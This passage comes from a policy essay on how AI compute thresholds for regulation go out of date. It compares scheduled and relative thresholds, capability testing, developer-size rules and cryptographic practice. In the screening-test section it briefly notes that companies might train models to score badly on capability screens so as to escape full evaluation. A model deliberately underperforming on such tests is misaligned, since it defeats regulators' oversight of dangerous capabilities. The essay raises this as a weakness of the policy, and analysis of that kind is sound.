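The number of regulated models may also differ from the forecast. Some models above the threshold are available only in China, and others may generate only images or video and so fall outside the EU's rules for general-purpose models. But Epoch AI's database leaves out little-noticed models, and companies that modify somebody else's model may take on duties of their own.

Even so, the workload looks heavy. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The median forecast implies about two models per person at the end of 2026 and nearly five at the end of 2028, though some of the older models will have gone out of use by then. Covering 165 models would leave the unit less time for the few that matter, and even less for examining models below the threshold.

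### Lowering the number on a schedule

The most direct way to keep a threshold from missing capable models is to lower it regularly. Suppose lawmakers set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, exactly the compute needed today for the capability they worry about, and review it every two years.

| Time since lawmakers set the figure | Compute needed at 3× a year | Compute needed at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
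| 6 months | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 years (first review) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 4 years (second review) | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 6 years (third review) | 1.4 × 10^23 | 10^20 |

With a two-year review cycle, the compute needed to reach the capability falls to a ninth of the threshold by the first review if efficiency improves 3× a year, and to a hundredth if it improves 10× a year. Updating the threshold closes the gap, which then starts to grow again. If the new figure takes six months to come into force, the gap grows to a factor of 16 or 316 first. A two-year cycle is tolerable at the lower rate. At the higher rate, the threshold is wrong by more than a factor of ten for half of every cycle, and even annual reviews would let the gap reach a factor of ten.

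A law could instead lower the threshold automatically, say by a factor of three every year, and use the reviews to correct the rate. If the compute needed fell 10× a year, the threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, whereas a fixed one would be 100 times too high. If the compute needed fell only 1.6× a year, the lowest published estimate, the threshold would be 3.5 times too low after two years and would cover some models unnecessarily. Developers would know the figure years ahead and could plan for it.

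The drawback of lowering a threshold is that it covers more models. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering the American threshold to 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026 would raise the number of covered models from 24 to 77. Further cuts would bring in smaller developers. At the end of 2023, Epoch AI's database had 4 models above 10^25 FLOP, 19 above 10^24 and 54 above 10^23, and it misses more of the small ones. Heim and Koessler consider this a reason to raise a threshold, because the requirements become a greater burden on companies with few resources and oversight becomes more expensive.

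Lowering the threshold also stops working eventually. *The Closing Window* argued in August 2026 that a lower limit does nothing about training on hardware that nobody monitors. One A100 chip at full speed performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year. In the example, the capability comes within reach of one such chip after four years if the compute required falls 10× a year, and after a little more than eight if it falls 3× a year.

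Developers might not have to wait that long, because they may learn to train one model across many small clusters, each within the rules. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each step makes monitoring more intrusive. *The Closing Window* therefore concludes that to hold AI back for more than a few months, a government would have to restrict research as well as training, for example by tracking researchers and interviewing them about their work. It rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and recommends that governments track chips and keep chip production concentrated in a few places while they still can.

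There are two good reasons to doubt that the end point is so near. First, the table uses the same rate of progress at every scale, but small models have gained much less than large ones, and Forethought expects a ban on large training runs to slow the gains further. A capability that a data centre can reach in 2026 may therefore stay out of reach of a single chip for much longer than four years. Second, the argument is about a ban that has to stop every dangerous model. *The Closing Window* accepts that comprehensive monitoring may not apply directly where the law only requires companies to report test results. Such a law relies mostly on companies with offices, staff and customers, which are easy to find however few chips they use. Regulators would lose track of hobbyists and criminals much sooner, but these groups would not have filed reports anyway.

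### Thresholds relative to the largest model

A relative threshold rises automatically as the largest models use more compute. In Kumar and Manning's example, the regulator identifies the largest model to date and, for the next three months, covers any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. The expected number of newly covered models hardly changes, with a median of 14 to 16 every year to 2028.

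That stability comes largely from the assumptions. Let C be the year's total training compute and s the share of it that the largest model takes, so that the largest model uses s × C. Models within a factor of ten of it use about 0.9 × C altogether. If the average one is 0.4 times the size of the largest, their number is

0.9 × C ÷ (0.4 × s × C) = 2.25 ÷ s

C cancels out, so growth in total compute doesn't affect the number of covered models. With s at 16%, near the middle of Kumar and Manning's range, that number is 14. It stays constant as long as the largest model's share does, and nobody knows whether it will. The real counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11. These are steadier than the growing count above a fixed threshold, but a regulator would still have had to handle nearly three times as many models in 2021 as in 2020.

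A relative threshold rises with the largest training runs, even as the compute needed for a given capability falls, which is a problem for anyone worried about dangerous models trained with little compute. If a company first reaches a dangerous capability with 10^27 FLOP, for example, the threshold might be set at 10^26. If the largest training runs then grow 4.5-fold a year, so does the threshold. Other developers could reach the same capability while staying below the threshold after about 11 months if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, or 7 months if it falls by a factor of 10. With the threshold fixed at 10^26 FLOP, it would take them about two years or one year, respectively.

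Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its position relative to the frontier. A relative threshold suits a regulator who mainly fears surprises from the newest models. It makes little sense for a specific danger such as help with building a biological weapon, because a model that can provide that help is no less dangerous after someone trains a larger one.

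Developers also could no longer tell from their own records whether the law covers them. They would need to know the size of the largest run, but a competitor may keep that figure secret, or the run may have taken place abroad. A regulator could publish the figure every quarter, but one company's exceptionally large run would still release most of its competitors from their legal duties at once.

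Lawmakers could combine a low fixed threshold for a simple duty, such as notifying the regulator, with a relative threshold for audits and full evaluations. This fits one of the two options that Kumar and Manning give governments, which is to lighten the duties for less risky models while hiring more staff. Their other option is to exempt some models entirely.

### Capability tests after a compute filter

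Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, then base a developer's obligations on tests of its model. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users to catch the most widely used models.

Tests are a good way to deal with models that a threshold covers unnecessarily. If a model above the threshold turns out to be unremarkable, the regulator can drop most of the requirements on it. Tests help much less with models that the threshold misses, because models below it are never tested.

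Under European law, 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities". A company whose model reaches them with 10^24 FLOP already has to notify the Commission, but there is no agreed way for it to know that the model has done so. The Commission can add benchmarks to the law by the same procedure it would use to change the threshold, and a recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* calls for benchmarks that strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks. However, LexisNexis reports that the Commission listed "systemic-risk criteria" among its de-prioritised items for 2026.

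With benchmarks in place, the EU could use a cheap screening step. Developers of models trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP would run a short set of standard tests and report the scores, and only high-scoring models would need a full evaluation. Some companies would be tempted to train their models to do badly on these tests, which is at least as hard to detect as the usual problem of training models to do well on benchmarks.

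*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. Compute is a crude measure, but a regulator can use it without knowing what to look for.

Heim and Koessler also discuss effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the developer's methods. If a method is ten times as efficient as the methods of 2023, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP counts as 10^26. A threshold in these units would correct for algorithmic progress automatically, but the adjustment is hard to agree on. Published estimates of the rate of progress run from 1.6× to 60× a year, so after two years the same training run could count as anything from 2.6 to 3,600 times its actual compute. Companies could not plan around a range that wide, and courts would struggle to settle disputes over it.

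### Rules based on the developer

The state laws already consider a developer's size, but only to decide which companies training models above 10^26 FLOP have the heaviest duties. A rule could instead drop the compute test and cover every model from any company whose revenue or research spending exceeds a set amount.

Such a rule would cope well with changes in method, because a large research budget pays for failed experiments, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and AI systems that do research inside the company. A count of one model's training compute includes only part of this. The rule would also cover a leading company's small distilled models, which may be very capable and still fall below any compute threshold. It could also require companies to tell the regulator how much compute their new methods save.

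Caputo similarly proposes that governments require more transparency and monitor other inputs, including data, inference compute and algorithmic innovation, because training compute may stop being the main source of progress. If that happens, he expects more companies to produce leading models, which would make it harder for regulators to rely on a general sense of which companies matter.

The weakness of a developer-based rule is that it doesn't cover the companies that follow the leading developers. In Mertens and colleagues' data, the models that reached a modest score with the least compute came from small developers, which no sensible size test would cover.

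A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date, and in one respect faster than a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of 3 each year and the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.6 (Lenstra's rate), the cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of almost 5. A company that always spends slightly less than the limit would therefore surpass what regulated companies can do today sooner than one that always stays slightly below a fixed compute threshold. A spending threshold reliably identifies the leading companies, but only because they keep spending more, and it is little help in identifying who else can now do what those companies could do two years ago.

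Lawmakers have tried spending tests only alongside other conditions. New York replaced its spending test with a revenue test before the law took effect. Revenue is easier to check than spending because companies already report it for tax, while a company can describe the same engineer's salary as either research or maintenance.

### What regulators could copy from cryptography

Cryptographers have several ways of dealing with numbers that better methods may overtake, and the most familiar is the safety margin. AES-128, for example, has three more rounds than the best attacks can break. Lawmakers can do the same by setting a threshold lower than currently seems necessary. To last through a two-year review cycle and six months of procedure, a threshold for a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would have to start at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP if the compute needed falls 3× a year, or 3 × 10^23 if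 it falls 10× a year.

But a margin causes more problems in law than in cryptography. Three extra rounds slow a cipher slightly, whereas a threshold at 3 × 10^23 FLOP would cover dozens of models that nobody considers dangerous, including some from 2022. Regulators could perhaps include a margin for the slower rate, but not one for the faster rate unless the duties are very light.

Designs with replaceable parts are easier to copy. PGP's developers, for example, could drop MD5 without inventing a new file format. The legal equivalent is to put the duties in the statute and the threshold in a rule that an agency can change. The EU has done this, but the three states have not. It is an easy improvement, but somebody still has to change the threshold, and the Commission has left its figure alone for years.

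A published retirement date puts some pressure on people to replace a standard. NIST could set 2010 as the date for leaving SHA-1 without knowing when anyone would find a collision, and users who met that date had moved well before the first collision was found. A compute threshold could also have an expiry date. If the threshold lapses on that date with nothing to replace it, the duties lapse too, so companies have an incentive to delay a replacement. If a lower threshold takes effect automatically, companies that want a higher one have to argue for it.

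Unlike these three habits, acting on partial breaks requires a regulator to measure progress in AI. Dobbertin's 1996 warning about MD5 was based on a specific result that others could check, and a regulator would need a comparable event to justify an early review.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the most practical suggestion, which is to adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than any model before it. Performance would be measured with a broad set of tests instead of tests for particular dangers. For example, if a score first took 10^26 FLOP and a later model reached it with 2 × 10^25, the regulator would have evidence that the compute needed had fallen fivefold and could start a review before the scheduled date. The proposal calls for a substantial safety margin until such tests become more precise, and does not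 specify which tests to use.

Tying a threshold to a test score could go wrong. In Scher's data, the measured rate of progress depended greatly on the score he chose. A single specialised model trained for the test could also lower the threshold for everybody. A regulator could require several developers to reach the score independently and on more than one test, and could use the result to trigger a review instead of changing the number directly. That would filter out most flukes but add a few months' delay.

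The bigger limitation is that the trigger depends on published results. Dobbertin announced his partial attack, but a company that finds a way to train its models with much less compute has good commercial reasons to keep it secret. Unless the law makes companies report such savings in confidence, the regulator will learn of them only when someone else releases a model trained with far less compute, and will need the fixed review date as a backstop.
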